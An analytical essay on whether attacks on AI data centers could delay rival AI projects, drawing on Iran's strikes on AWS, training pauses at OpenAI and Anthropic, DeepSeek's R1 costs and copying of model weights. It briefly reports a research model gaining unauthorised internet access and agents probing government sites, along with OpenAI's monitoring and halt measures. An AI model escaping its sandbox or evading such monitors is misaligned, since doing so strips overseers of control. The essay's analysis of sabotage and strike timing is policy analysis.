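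Amazon stopped charging customers in the two affected regions. Waiving the March charges cost an estimated $150 million, according to an Ars Technica report copied on chat.macaw.me. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) gives AWS's revenue for April to June as $42.2 billion, or about $14 billion a month. If $150 million was close to a normal month's charges for both regions, the strikes disrupted roughly 1% of AWS's business. The share may be higher, since customers probably used the regions less than usual in March.

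The storage service was the clearest example of a service resuming before all its stored data was available. By 3 March Amazon had changed its software so that customers in the UAE could save and retrieve new files. They still could not retrieve many older files, because that depended on repairing the damaged sites.

Some of that information is permanently lost. In its notices of 15 September, which Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* reproduces, Amazon said it could not restore anything that customers had kept only in the Bahrain region or only in zone 2 of the UAE. It was still trying to recover zones 1 and 3, although zone 1 had been working normally in early March. Amazon said that most customers had been able to resume operations in other regions, but it did not say how many customers had lost data or how much they had lost.

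On 2 March, Amazon first suggested that customers using its Bahrain region back up their data outside it. According to MongoDB's log, the region failed sometime between 26 March and 1 April, so customers had between 24 and 30 days to act. For each of them, completing a copy outside the region was something like a point of no return. Before that, losing the region could destroy their data permanently, but afterwards it could only interrupt their work while they set up again elsewhere. Outsiders could not have seen most of these copies being made, and the same problem arises with copies of a model's weights.

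### Iran's reasons and the threat to Stargate

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which claimed the strikes, said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the United States military, according to Haranas. By that account, the strikes were retaliation or an attempt to weaken an enemy during a war, rather than preventive strikes. Iran also had no deadline to meet, since Amazon's Bahrain region had been open since 2019 and its UAE region since 2022.

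A few weeks later Iran threatened a site that AI developers do plan to use. Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, is a planned 1 GW cluster whose partners include OpenAI, Nvidia, Oracle and the Emirati company G42. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI's $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported on 6 April that a senior Guard Corps officer had appeared in a video promising the site's "complete and utter annihilation". w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) also reported the threat, and added that the Guard Corps had named 18 technology companies as "legitimate targets".

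The Stargate site was still under development, and its first 200 MW were due to start up later in 2026. A government that wanted to keep the cluster from ever training a model might have set that startup as its deadline. Iran instead said it would attack Stargate if the United States attacked Iranian power plants, a condition unrelated to AI. The data center was valuable to Iran as a target it could threaten in return. A ceasefire began on 8 April, two days after the reports.

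The stage of construction may matter less to an attacker than it does in the theory of preventive strikes. An unfinished $30 billion campus is already valuable enough for a state to gain leverage by threatening it. Because it has few customers, it could also be a more attractive target than a working cloud region for a state that wants to hurt the owner without cutting off hospitals or banks.

### What carries over to a training cluster

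Losing stored information should be less of a problem for a competent AI developer than it was for AWS's customers. AWS left many of them to decide whether to keep copies in another region, and some still had none after more than three weeks of war. A developer can make that decision once for the whole project, and the essential files are small enough to copy easily. At least one copy should be kept in another region, because in Bahrain a second copy in a neighboring building would have survived the first strike but might have been lost in the second disruption.

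A training run would be harder to move than ordinary cloud work. Cloud services handle huge numbers of small, separate tasks, so AWS could send many of them to another zone within hours. A training run needs thousands of chips working in sync, so a developer that lost its site would have to find another large block of similar chips before it could resume from a checkpoint.

It would also be giving up a much larger share of its capacity. If a company whose computers are all busy loses 1% of them and spreads the work evenly over the rest, a 100-day job takes about 101 days. If it loses 20%, the job takes 125. AWS's Gulf regions were probably closer to the first case, whereas Colossus 2 will be closer to the second even after SpaceX finishes its other sites. Renting replacements could also be difficult. Justin Copie, whose company Innovative Solutions is an AWS partner, told Haranas that people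 don't realize how scarce computing capacity is, including the capacity to run AI models.

The six-month minimum for replacing hardware is a poor guide to how long a training cluster would take to rebuild. xAI built the first cluster at Colossus 2 in only eight months. Amazon expects to give its next update on Bahrain about ten months after the first damage. It could presumably have moved faster, but most of its customers had left, and in March it was warning that conditions in the region remained unpredictable. A government that considered an AI project vital would push much harder to rebuild, possibly somewhere safer, but it would need the newest AI chips, which are harder to get than ordinary servers. Its delay could therefore be shorter or longer than Amazon's.

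The strikes do show how poorly anyone could have predicted the recovery time. Amazon had engineers on site and complete records of its equipment, and its recovery estimate for Bahrain still went from hours to months. A foreign government would know less. If it attacked a cluster to gain a year, it might not learn for a long time whether it had gained a year or a few weeks, particularly if the developer had an incentive to hide how quickly it was recovering.

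A strike on a frontier AI cluster would harm customers in the same way only if the cluster has outside users, as Colossus 2 does. Most customers in the Gulf could recover by moving their workloads elsewhere, so the disruption was costly but, for them, temporary. Such disruption is a much weaker deterrent to an attack than the radioactive fallout Israel feared at Osirak.

The political consequences of a peacetime attack remain unknown. Iran was already exchanging fire with the United States when it damaged Amazon's buildings, and those buildings were in third countries. A strike on a data center inside China, which some writers have proposed, could start a war.

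## Starting a training run: the pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI

Once a cluster has power, its owner can start a training run, and a government that fears the resulting model might treat the first day of training as its deadline for acting. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to hold back training. Neither had been attacked, but their decisions give some evidence of what a project loses when a run stops partway or starts late, and of how much outsiders can see.

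### What the companies stopped

OpenAI was the first of the two companies to pause. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, it said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety rules. The two weeks were over by then, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Many other jobs were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety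 monitoring*.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called it the company's second pause in three months. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quoted OpenAI as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

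Anthropic delayed a training run that had not yet begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay about slowing AI development published on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (Amodei, 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* reproduces the passage (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety projects, and that its existing models stayed available (Rojas, 2026).

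Anthropic was holding back pretraining, whereas OpenAI's August pause affected the reinforcement learning that comes later. Models improve through both, so a developer that has postponed its next pretraining run can keep making its existing models more capable through reinforcement learning. A common measure of pretraining is loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explains that loss leaves out everything reinforcement learning adds, including much of a model's skill at writing code and solving science problems.

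### Why six weeks shrinks to a few days

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, put Anthropic's delay into its model of how AI development speeds up as AI does more of the research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in this model, postponing the run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher and describes the group's related estimates as very uncertain.

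The most important assumption is that Anthropic's research continues while the run waits. Researchers can still test new methods on small models and improve the large ones they have, with AI systems to help them. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI.

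Postponing the next model doesn't take away that help. It takes away only the extra help that the next model would have given for six weeks. Suppose the new model would raise the speed from 1.7 to 1.8:

- With the old model, 42 days of work produce 42 × 1.7 = 71.4 days of progress at the unassisted rate.
- With the new model, they produce 42 × 1.8 = 75.6.
- The difference is 4.2, which the company can make up in 4.2 ÷ 1.8 = about 2.3 days once it has the new model.

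The 1.8 is invented, and the AI Futures Project's model is more complicated than this. If the new model would raise the speed to 2.0, the same calculation gives a delay of about six days, still far less than six weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to study a different policy and gives a similar explanation: research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

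A delayed training run can make up some of the lost time because researchers meanwhile find ways to get the same result with less computing. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls this an algorithmic overhang and gives it as a reason not to delay training itself. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given result every year, a run that would have taken 100 days in November would take about 92 in early January. That recovers only eight of the 42 days, so most of the shrinkage in the AI Futures Project's result has to come from research that continued during the delay.

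This reasoning works best if the dangerous capabilities arrive a model or two later. If the postponed model was going to have them, its users would get them nearly six weeks late, minus any time the better methods recovered. The estimate also covers only the pretraining delay, and moving more than 100 people away from capabilities work could slow Anthropic further.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of that lead over China, measured by who finishes a comparable model first. If the concern is how soon anyone reaches a dangerous level of ability, the relevant number is Lifland's figure of a few days, which is a good reason to doubt that postponing single runs does much. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development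 as a whole, and thinks that even Anthropic's separate plan to wait 14 days before using each new model for research would matter more than postponing single runs, if the company kept to it.

### A pause is much milder than an attack

The same ratio does not apply to a cluster that someone has destroyed. It would shrink a year to about three weeks, as it shrinks six weeks to two or three days. But Anthropic kept all its chips, and could use the ones it had set aside for pretraining to run experiments, post-train existing models or serve customers. A destroyed cluster can do none of this until it is replaced. The research that makes up for lost time in the AI Futures Project's model also needs computing power.

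How much a developer could still do after an attack would depend on the chips it had elsewhere. A company that lost its only large cluster would lose its experiments along with its training run. One that lost a fifth of its chips could give the rest to its most important research and postpone other work, a setback more like Anthropic's delay. An attack would probably set a developer's capabilities back by between three weeks and the full year in that example, and nobody has published an estimate that would narrow the range much.

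OpenAI's pause was more like an attack in one respect, because it stopped work already under way. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI shut off its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then went through the remaining jobs one at a time. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Much of the delay came from changing the systems around the models, and a developer recovering from sabotage might have to do the same work before it trusted its cluster again. But OpenAI kept its buildings, chips and saved models, and it chose when to start again.

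OpenAI has since made stopping a run a routine safety measure. Its new monitoring tools are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they have to pause the run, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI reported in November that a central system can also cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A developer would be unlikely to adopt such rules if stopping a run meant losing it.

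### Interrupting a 100-day run

Checkpoints limit how much training is lost in such interruptions. In an invented example, a run needs 100 days on a cluster that would take 365 days to replace, and the developer has no spare. An attack destroys the cluster just before the run starts, at the end of day 1, or at the end of day 60. The cases differ only in when the attack happens and whether the developer has been copying a checkpoint to another site once a day. If it has, it loses at most one day of training.

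| Cluster destroyed | Checkpoint stored elsewhere? | Time to replace | Time to redo | Delay bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the start | Nothing to save yet | 365 days | 0 days | 365 days |
| End of day 1 | No | 365 days | 1 day | 366 days |
| End of day 1 | Yes | 365 days | at most 1 day | at most 366 days |
| End of day 60 | No | 365 days | 60 days | 425 days |
| End of day 60 | Yes | 365 days | at most 1 day | at most 366 days |

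Starting the run changes the delay by a day. Two months of training without a backup add two months, and the backup removes almost all of that. Even if the attack came in the last hour of day 100, before the developer had saved anything elsewhere, the delay would be 465 days, 78% of it from replacing the cluster. The lost work can't exceed the length of the run, so replacing the cluster accounts for most of the delay whenever it takes longer than the run.

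The small change is also in the wrong direction to create a deadline. An attack achieves slightly more each day if the run has no backup, because there is more work to destroy, and about the same each day if it has one. The start of training also doesn't put more bystanders at risk. A government would gain nothing by hurrying to attack on day 1, unless it feared missing the end of the run or doubted that it could attack later.

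The table probably overstates the value of the lost work, because methods would improve during the year of rebuilding. Suppose again that the computing needed for a given result halves every year. When the new cluster is ready, the developer could start from scratch with the new methods and finish in 50 days, or resume the old run from its day-59 checkpoint with the old methods and finish in 41. The checkpoint would then save only nine days, and the developer might abandon it for a more modern design. Without any checkpoint, the delay would be 375 days instead of 425.

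Sabotage can also spoil a run without damaging the chips. In *Refining MAIM*, MIRI points out that developers can respond to an interruption by going back to an earlier checkpoint. The time to replace is then close to zero, and the delay depends almost entirely on how old the last good checkpoint is. Suppose sabotage starts to damage the model on day 40 of the invented run and the developer notices on day 60. The checkpoints from those 20 days may be useless, but the earlier ones are fine, so the run finishes 20 days late, plus however long it takes to find and fix the fault. If the developer had to start again from the beginning, it would lose 60 days. To delay the project by a year this way, a saboteur would have to ruin one run after another, while the developer had every reason to look for the cause.

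This complicates the case for MAIM, whose supporters hope that limited sabotage could keep a rival in check without a war. Sabotage that leaves the hardware intact delays the rival by weeks. Delaying it by a year would require either destroying a large and expensive site, which risks retaliation, or sabotage that the developer repeatedly failed to prevent.

### Whether outsiders could see a run begin

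Outsiders learned about all these pauses from the companies. OpenAI announced its two-week August pause after it had ended, and the September pause while it was still going on. Amodei announced Anthropic's pause on November 30, at the end of the month in which the company had originally planned to start its run.

A foreign government with an excellent source might have learned in October that Anthropic would begin pretraining in November. It would have been wrong by at least six weeks because of a decision that satellite images would not have shown. Israel's two possible dates for Osirak were about that far apart, so an error of this size doesn't by itself make a deadline useless. But at al-Kibar, Israel could check its estimate against the canals that Syria was digging. Construction shows roughly when a cluster will be able to train a model, but the owner then chooses when to start.

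A cluster might look the same on the day a company postpones a training run, with its cooling fans still running. Chips are too expensive to leave idle, so the company will usually find other work for them.

Even well-informed readers in Anthropic's own country could not check what Amodei had told them. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post on the discussion forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that making such a public claim falsely would be egregious, and that somebody would blow the whistle. That seems a fair reason to believe Anthropic, but it helps less in detecting a training run that a company has never mentioned, because employees then have no public lie to expose.

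It is also somewhat unclear which training would count, since a red line at "starting a frontier training run" could cover pretraining, reinforcement learning or both. If it covered only pretraining, a developer could keep improving its existing models without crossing it. A rival might see a violation several times a year if it covered every large run.

Companies could make training easier to follow by publishing more about it. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a chart of the company's pretraining loss over time, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. Pachocki had proposed that developers agree not to go beyond certain levels of loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such limits would help, but warn that developers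 could game the measure. Pachocki acknowledges that pretraining loss doesn't capture advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. A published loss comes from a model that is already at least partly trained, so it would show a run's progress better than when the run started.

A proposal by annawang would give an auditor more exact dates. Developers would send the auditor a short digital fingerprint of each checkpoint they wanted to use internally, then test the checkpoint for a fixed number of days. The proposal is meant to catch dangerous behavior before a company's own staff rely on a model, but the filings would also leave a dated record of the training's progress. A rival government would have to trust the auditor or have its own auditor with access. It would also have to trust that the developer had no unreported run under way.

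## Finishing a training run: DeepSeek's R1 and models that keep being trained

A government that couldn't tell when a rival's training run began might wait for it to end. After that, attacking the cluster won't stop the model if the developer keeps a copy of the weights somewhere safe. But it is hard to decide which point counts as the end. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of recommendations for a possible American government project, suggests pausing before pretraining, between pretraining and post-training, and before the project's own staff start using a model. Public release, if it happens, may come even later.

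DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, published unusually detailed figures for the first two of these stages. It released a model called V3 in December 2024, followed in January 2025 by R1, which works through problems at length before answering. DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3-Base, the version of V3 that came straight out of pretraining.

### What the two cost figures include

News reports usually put training costs at about $5.6 million for V3 and $294,000 for R1. DeepSeek gave the first figure in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The second is in the supplement to the version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that Nature published later that year, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* points out that this was the company's first estimate of R1's cost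 and was not in the January version of the paper.

Both figures are the number of chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 | 54 days on 2,048 chips |
| V3 training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 | about 2 days on 2,048 chips |
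| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 | not given |
| R1-Zero, a first reasoning model | 101,000 | $202,000 | 8 days on 512 chips |
| Preparing example answers for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 | not given |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 | 3 days on 512 chips |

The chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 are plausible. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6 × N × D rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, or 3.4 × 10¹⁴ per chip per second over the reported pretraining time, which is a realistic speed. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) makes a similar check with slightly different assumptions and predicts 2.5 million chip-hours, against the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported for all of V3's training. These checks show that one such run could have cost this much, but they can't show how many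 other runs DeepSeek needed first.

DeepSeek acknowledged that V3's figure leaves out its earlier research and trial runs. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* notes that estimates for the V3 project range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million. R1's figure leaves out V3-Base, which R1 depended on, and DeepSeek's earlier experiments with a smaller model on older chips. The two projects also overlap, because DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to teach V3 to reason. Some version of R1 therefore existed before V3 came out, and V3's 5,000 hours of post-training seem too few to include the work of making it.

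The larger estimates are better for judging what it takes to build a model like V3 for the first time. But if an attacker had destroyed the results of V3's pretraining, DeepSeek would have had to repeat only the run, since its researchers would still have known which methods worked. DeepSeek's narrow figure, which comes to 54 days on the same number of chips, is therefore the better one for the "time to redo lost work" in the delay formula.

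### How V3-Base became R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero entirely by reinforcement learning. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program then checked each one, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running computer code against a set of tests, and scored it against the others:

*score = (answer's reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards*

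Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, leaving aside a separate reward for correct formatting. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, no answer is better than the others and the model learns nothing from that question.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. The trained model tended to mix Chinese and English in its reasoning, so DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained R1 with a combination of example answers and reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, about the same as OpenAI's o1, a leading reasoning model of the time. The ordinary version of V3 scored 39.2%.

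The improvement was uneven. R1 beat 96% of human competitors on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, whereas V3 had beaten 59%. On a test of fixing problems in real software, the score rose only from 42% to 49%. DeepSeek said it had not done much reinforcement learning on such work because checking it takes a long time.

Pretraining may have been the decisive step after all, although the model's potential became visible only after DeepSeek had found a way to train it. Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes gets the answer right, and DeepSeek's researchers concluded that pretrained models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". They also noted that V3's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code. But an outsider testing V3-Base on the day pretraining ended would have seen it fail five out of six AIME problems.

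### What an attack at the end of pretraining would have delayed

R1's training, including training R1-Zero and generating the example answers, used 147,000 chip-hours, about 5.5% as many as V3's pretraining. DeepSeek could do this training in about 12 days with a quarter of V3's chips. The end of pretraining therefore matters in a way that its start did not, because the developer can then continue without the large cluster.

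The table estimates the delay to R1 if an attack had destroyed the 2,048-chip cluster and DeepSeek had immediately resumed from a recent checkpoint on 512 similar chips elsewhere. The estimates assume that the work divides evenly among the chips and that each stage starts as soon as the previous one ends.

| When the attack comes | Chip-hours left before R1 | Original time left | Time left on 512 chips | Delay bought |
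|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before pretraining | 2,930,000 | 69 days | 238 days | about 170 days |
| Halfway through pretraining | 1,598,000 | 41 days | 130 days | about 89 days |
| End of pretraining | 266,000 | 14 days | 22 days | about 7 days |
| After the training on longer texts | 147,000 | 12 days | 12 days | none |

In the earlier example of a 100-day run with no spare chips, the delay was about a year whenever the attack came. Here the delay falls steadily, with no sudden drop, because each day of pretraining leaves less work for the smaller cluster. By the end of pretraining, an attack on the large cluster could hardly have delayed R1. If DeepSeek had no other chips, the delay would have lasted until it found 512, which would still have been easier than replacing all 2,048.

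A government that waited to judge the model at the end of pretraining before deciding would therefore have learned that the model was poor at mathematics just as it lost the chance to delay the better one. It might also have stopped watching. The remaining work needed less than 0.05% as many chips as Colossus 2 now has, measured in H100-equivalents, which is far too few to identify from cooling equipment in a satellite photograph. The V3 report publicly mentioned an R1-series model in December 2024, but investors began selling technology stocks in large numbers only after DeepSeek's releases in January, which included R1's weights.

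Like DeepSeek with R1, the Chinese developer MiniMax spent little on reinforcement learning for its M1 model. The run also used 512 H800s, took three weeks and cost about $530,000, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). The largest developers now plan large reinforcement learning runs, like the one OpenAI put on hold in August 2026, so these ratios are probably too low for them. As post-training grows, the end of pretraining becomes a worse guide to when a model is ready, although an attack on a large cluster could again delay the later stages.

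### Releases a few weeks apart

By late 2026 the leading developers were releasing models so often that no single model looked like the end of a project. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Just over a week later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as Claude Fable 5.2.

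Four releases do not necessarily mean four pretraining runs, and outsiders cannot tell from a version number which parts of the training are new. They also cannot tell from a release how far the developer has progressed, because the leading companies have stronger models they have not released.

A model can also become more capable after its training ends. MIRI points to scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools, divide a task into steps and check its own work. Developers can improve the scaffolding without another training run. MIRI also argues that a model built to be the best at programming would probably be better at AI research too, whether or not its developer intended that. A rival could therefore have reason to worry about a run with an ordinary commercial purpose.

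### Most of the research happens outside the final run

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure leaves out research, which is a large part of AI development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used evidence that became available after MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Z.ai, sold shares to the public. They define the final run as the one that produces a named model. Before that run, companies use computing power to conduct experiments at various scales, generate training data and train models they never release. OpenAI followed the same pattern in 2024, using more computing power for experiments than for final runs and serving customers combined, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

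Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At the 2026 rate, the company spends as much as V3's reported training cost about every 75 minutes.

Suppose a developer uses a fifth of its research computing for a final training run and the rest for experiments. If it lost every checkpoint of that run, it would have to use that fifth again. It would not have to repeat the experiments, because their results are in its code and records and its researchers remember them. Iraq's scientists likewise kept their knowledge after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor. Losing the cluster would set the developer back further, since experiments for later models would stop too.

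### Whether a single run could still be decisive

Michael Mazarr, a defense analyst at the research organization RAND, thinks no single step is likely to settle the competition. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at a very wide range of tasks, to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps". He expects some fields to improve much sooner than others, and many discoveries to take years to yield practical advantages. On this view, no one moment would give a country the chance to dominate the rest, and rivals would have less reason to attack preemptively. Mazarr accepts that this could change if a single, profound threshold appeared.

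The frequent releases of 2026 fit his account, but gradual progress can be fast. R1-Zero went from failing most AIME problems to solving most of them in about eight days. Part of the improvement came abruptly when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of the model's answers, about four-fifths of the way through its training steps. If a similar jump happened in a more dangerous skill, such as hacking, a rival might have very little time to react. The jump could also come from a run much too small for anyone to have picked out in advance.

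One very large run might also produce a sudden jump. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that left the victim unable to strike back in the same way. The testimony draws on a longer RAND paper with the same title, in which Jim Mitre and Joel Predd argue that a very expensive training run might yield nothing or a breakthrough, and that the developer may recognize only afterwards that it has crossed a threshold. The many small improvements so far can't rule this out, because nobody has yet done the larger run.

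The size of a possible surprise depends partly on how much a developer can enlarge a run without outsiders noticing. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, so a developer whose runs normally last 100 days could make one up to about 2.7 times as long. It could also cancel its experiments and give the run all of its research computing power. If final runs normally get a fifth of that power, this would multiply the run's share by five. Together, the two changes would make the run more than 13 times as large without any new buildings.

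A commercial developer would have good reasons not to do this. It would fall behind on new methods while its competitors released models every few weeks, and the run might fail because of a problem that a small experiment would have caught. A government-backed project that believed in a decisive run might accept those risks. A hundredfold increase, such as from a $10 billion run to a $1 trillion run, would be much harder to hide. The larger run would cost 20 times the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spending on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. It would require years of construction, which satellites could track.

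Outsiders who can see the computing power still have a poor basis for predicting what it will produce. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that people outside the leading companies don't understand well how better data, better algorithms, more reinforcement learning and larger models each contribute to new abilities. If Mitre and Predd are right, even the developers may not know what a model can do until they test it.

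A training run could therefore be decisive without giving anyone a usable deadline. Israel knew roughly when Osirak would start up, and that bombing it after that would have different consequences. A government that feared a decisive training run would have to attack before the run produced evidence that it was decisive, and would face the same choice with every large run that followed. Like Mueller, Mitre expects leaders' beliefs about a rival's progress to matter, so even a run that would have yielded nothing could start a war.

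## Copying and publishing a model's weights

Once a developer has a copy of a model's weights away from the cluster, bombing the cluster can't destroy the trained model. No other step in an AI project does as much to protect the result from bombing. It is a little like moving plutonium from a reactor to a hidden bunker, except that the developer can keep copies of the weights in any number of places at once.

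### How small a frontier model is

A model with 2 trillion weights (usually called parameters in company announcements), each stored in one byte, takes up 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes (GB). A connection of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 GB a second, so sending the file takes 2,000 ÷ 1.25 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

To run the model, the owner has to load the weights into the memory of AI chips. If each chip has 192 GB, 11 chips can hold the model (2,000 ÷ 192 = 10.4), though the owner would want a few more because the chips also need memory for the text they are processing. The 100,000-chip training cluster in the earlier examples has about 9,000 times as many chips. Eleven chips, with their servers and cooling, draw roughly 20 kilowatts, which is less than a fast charger for electric cars draws. Epoch AI could not find a setup this small with the methods it used to measure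 Colossus 2 from space.

These numbers are realistic for current models. Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. When Moonshot published them in July 2026, K3 became the largest open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026) and would take 21 minutes over the same connection. K3's file is smaller than the one in the example because Moonshot stores most of the weights in about half a byte each. A user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running the model on two servers with a total of 16 Nvidia H200 chips, where each chip holds about 103 GB of weights. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so Colossus 2 has nearly 70,000 times the computing capacity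 of those two servers.

A developer's own copy may be larger. K3.1 Pro, an improved version of K3, takes up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Sending it would take an hour and a quarter.

### Copies from partway through training

A developer can have weights worth copying before training ends. The cluster saves its first checkpoint soon after the run starts, and each later checkpoint reflects more training. If DeepSeek had sent a checkpoint to another city at the end of every day of V3's pretraining, it would have sent 54 copies, each with one more day of training than the one before.

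Checkpoints take longer to send than finished weights because they are larger. A common arrangement uses 14 bytes per weight: two for the weight itself, four for a more precise version of it, and eight for two running averages that guide the next adjustment. A checkpoint with 2 trillion weights is therefore 28 terabytes. Sending it at 10 gigabits per second takes a little over six hours, so a developer could send one every night.

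Developers can also train a finished model further to make a better one. DeepSeek released V4 first as a preview with 1.6 trillion weights and later as a general version, labeled 0813, with 1.7 trillion, according to SemiAnalysis. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training. On Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, the extra training raised the score from 56% to 61%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well models work through a computer's command line, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Anyone who downloaded K3 in July therefore had the model that Moonshot improved and launched as K3.1 Pro in October. But making the same improvements would have taken a lot of computing power and training tasks from hundreds of fields.

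A government that wanted to attack before the weights were copied or published would have to decide which of these outcomes it wanted to prevent. It would also struggle to tell whether it was too late, because a half-hour file transfer leaves nothing to photograph. The safest assumption for an outsider is that a competent developer has a copy of its latest checkpoint elsewhere within a day or so of starting a run. If so, the model is still nearly worthless when destroying one site stops being enough to erase its training.

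### Backups, a rival's copy and publication

The consequences of copying depend on who ends up with the file.

| Event | Who has the weights | What becomes irreversible | Effect on a later attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer stores a backup | The developer | Nothing for the developer, which can delete the backup | Destroying the cluster no longer destroys the model |
| A rival gets a copy | The developer and the rival | The developer's loss of exclusive control | The rival has less reason to attack, and a third country would have two projects to stop |
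| The developer publishes the weights | Anyone who downloads them | Everyone's loss of control over who has the model | No attack can remove the model from the world |

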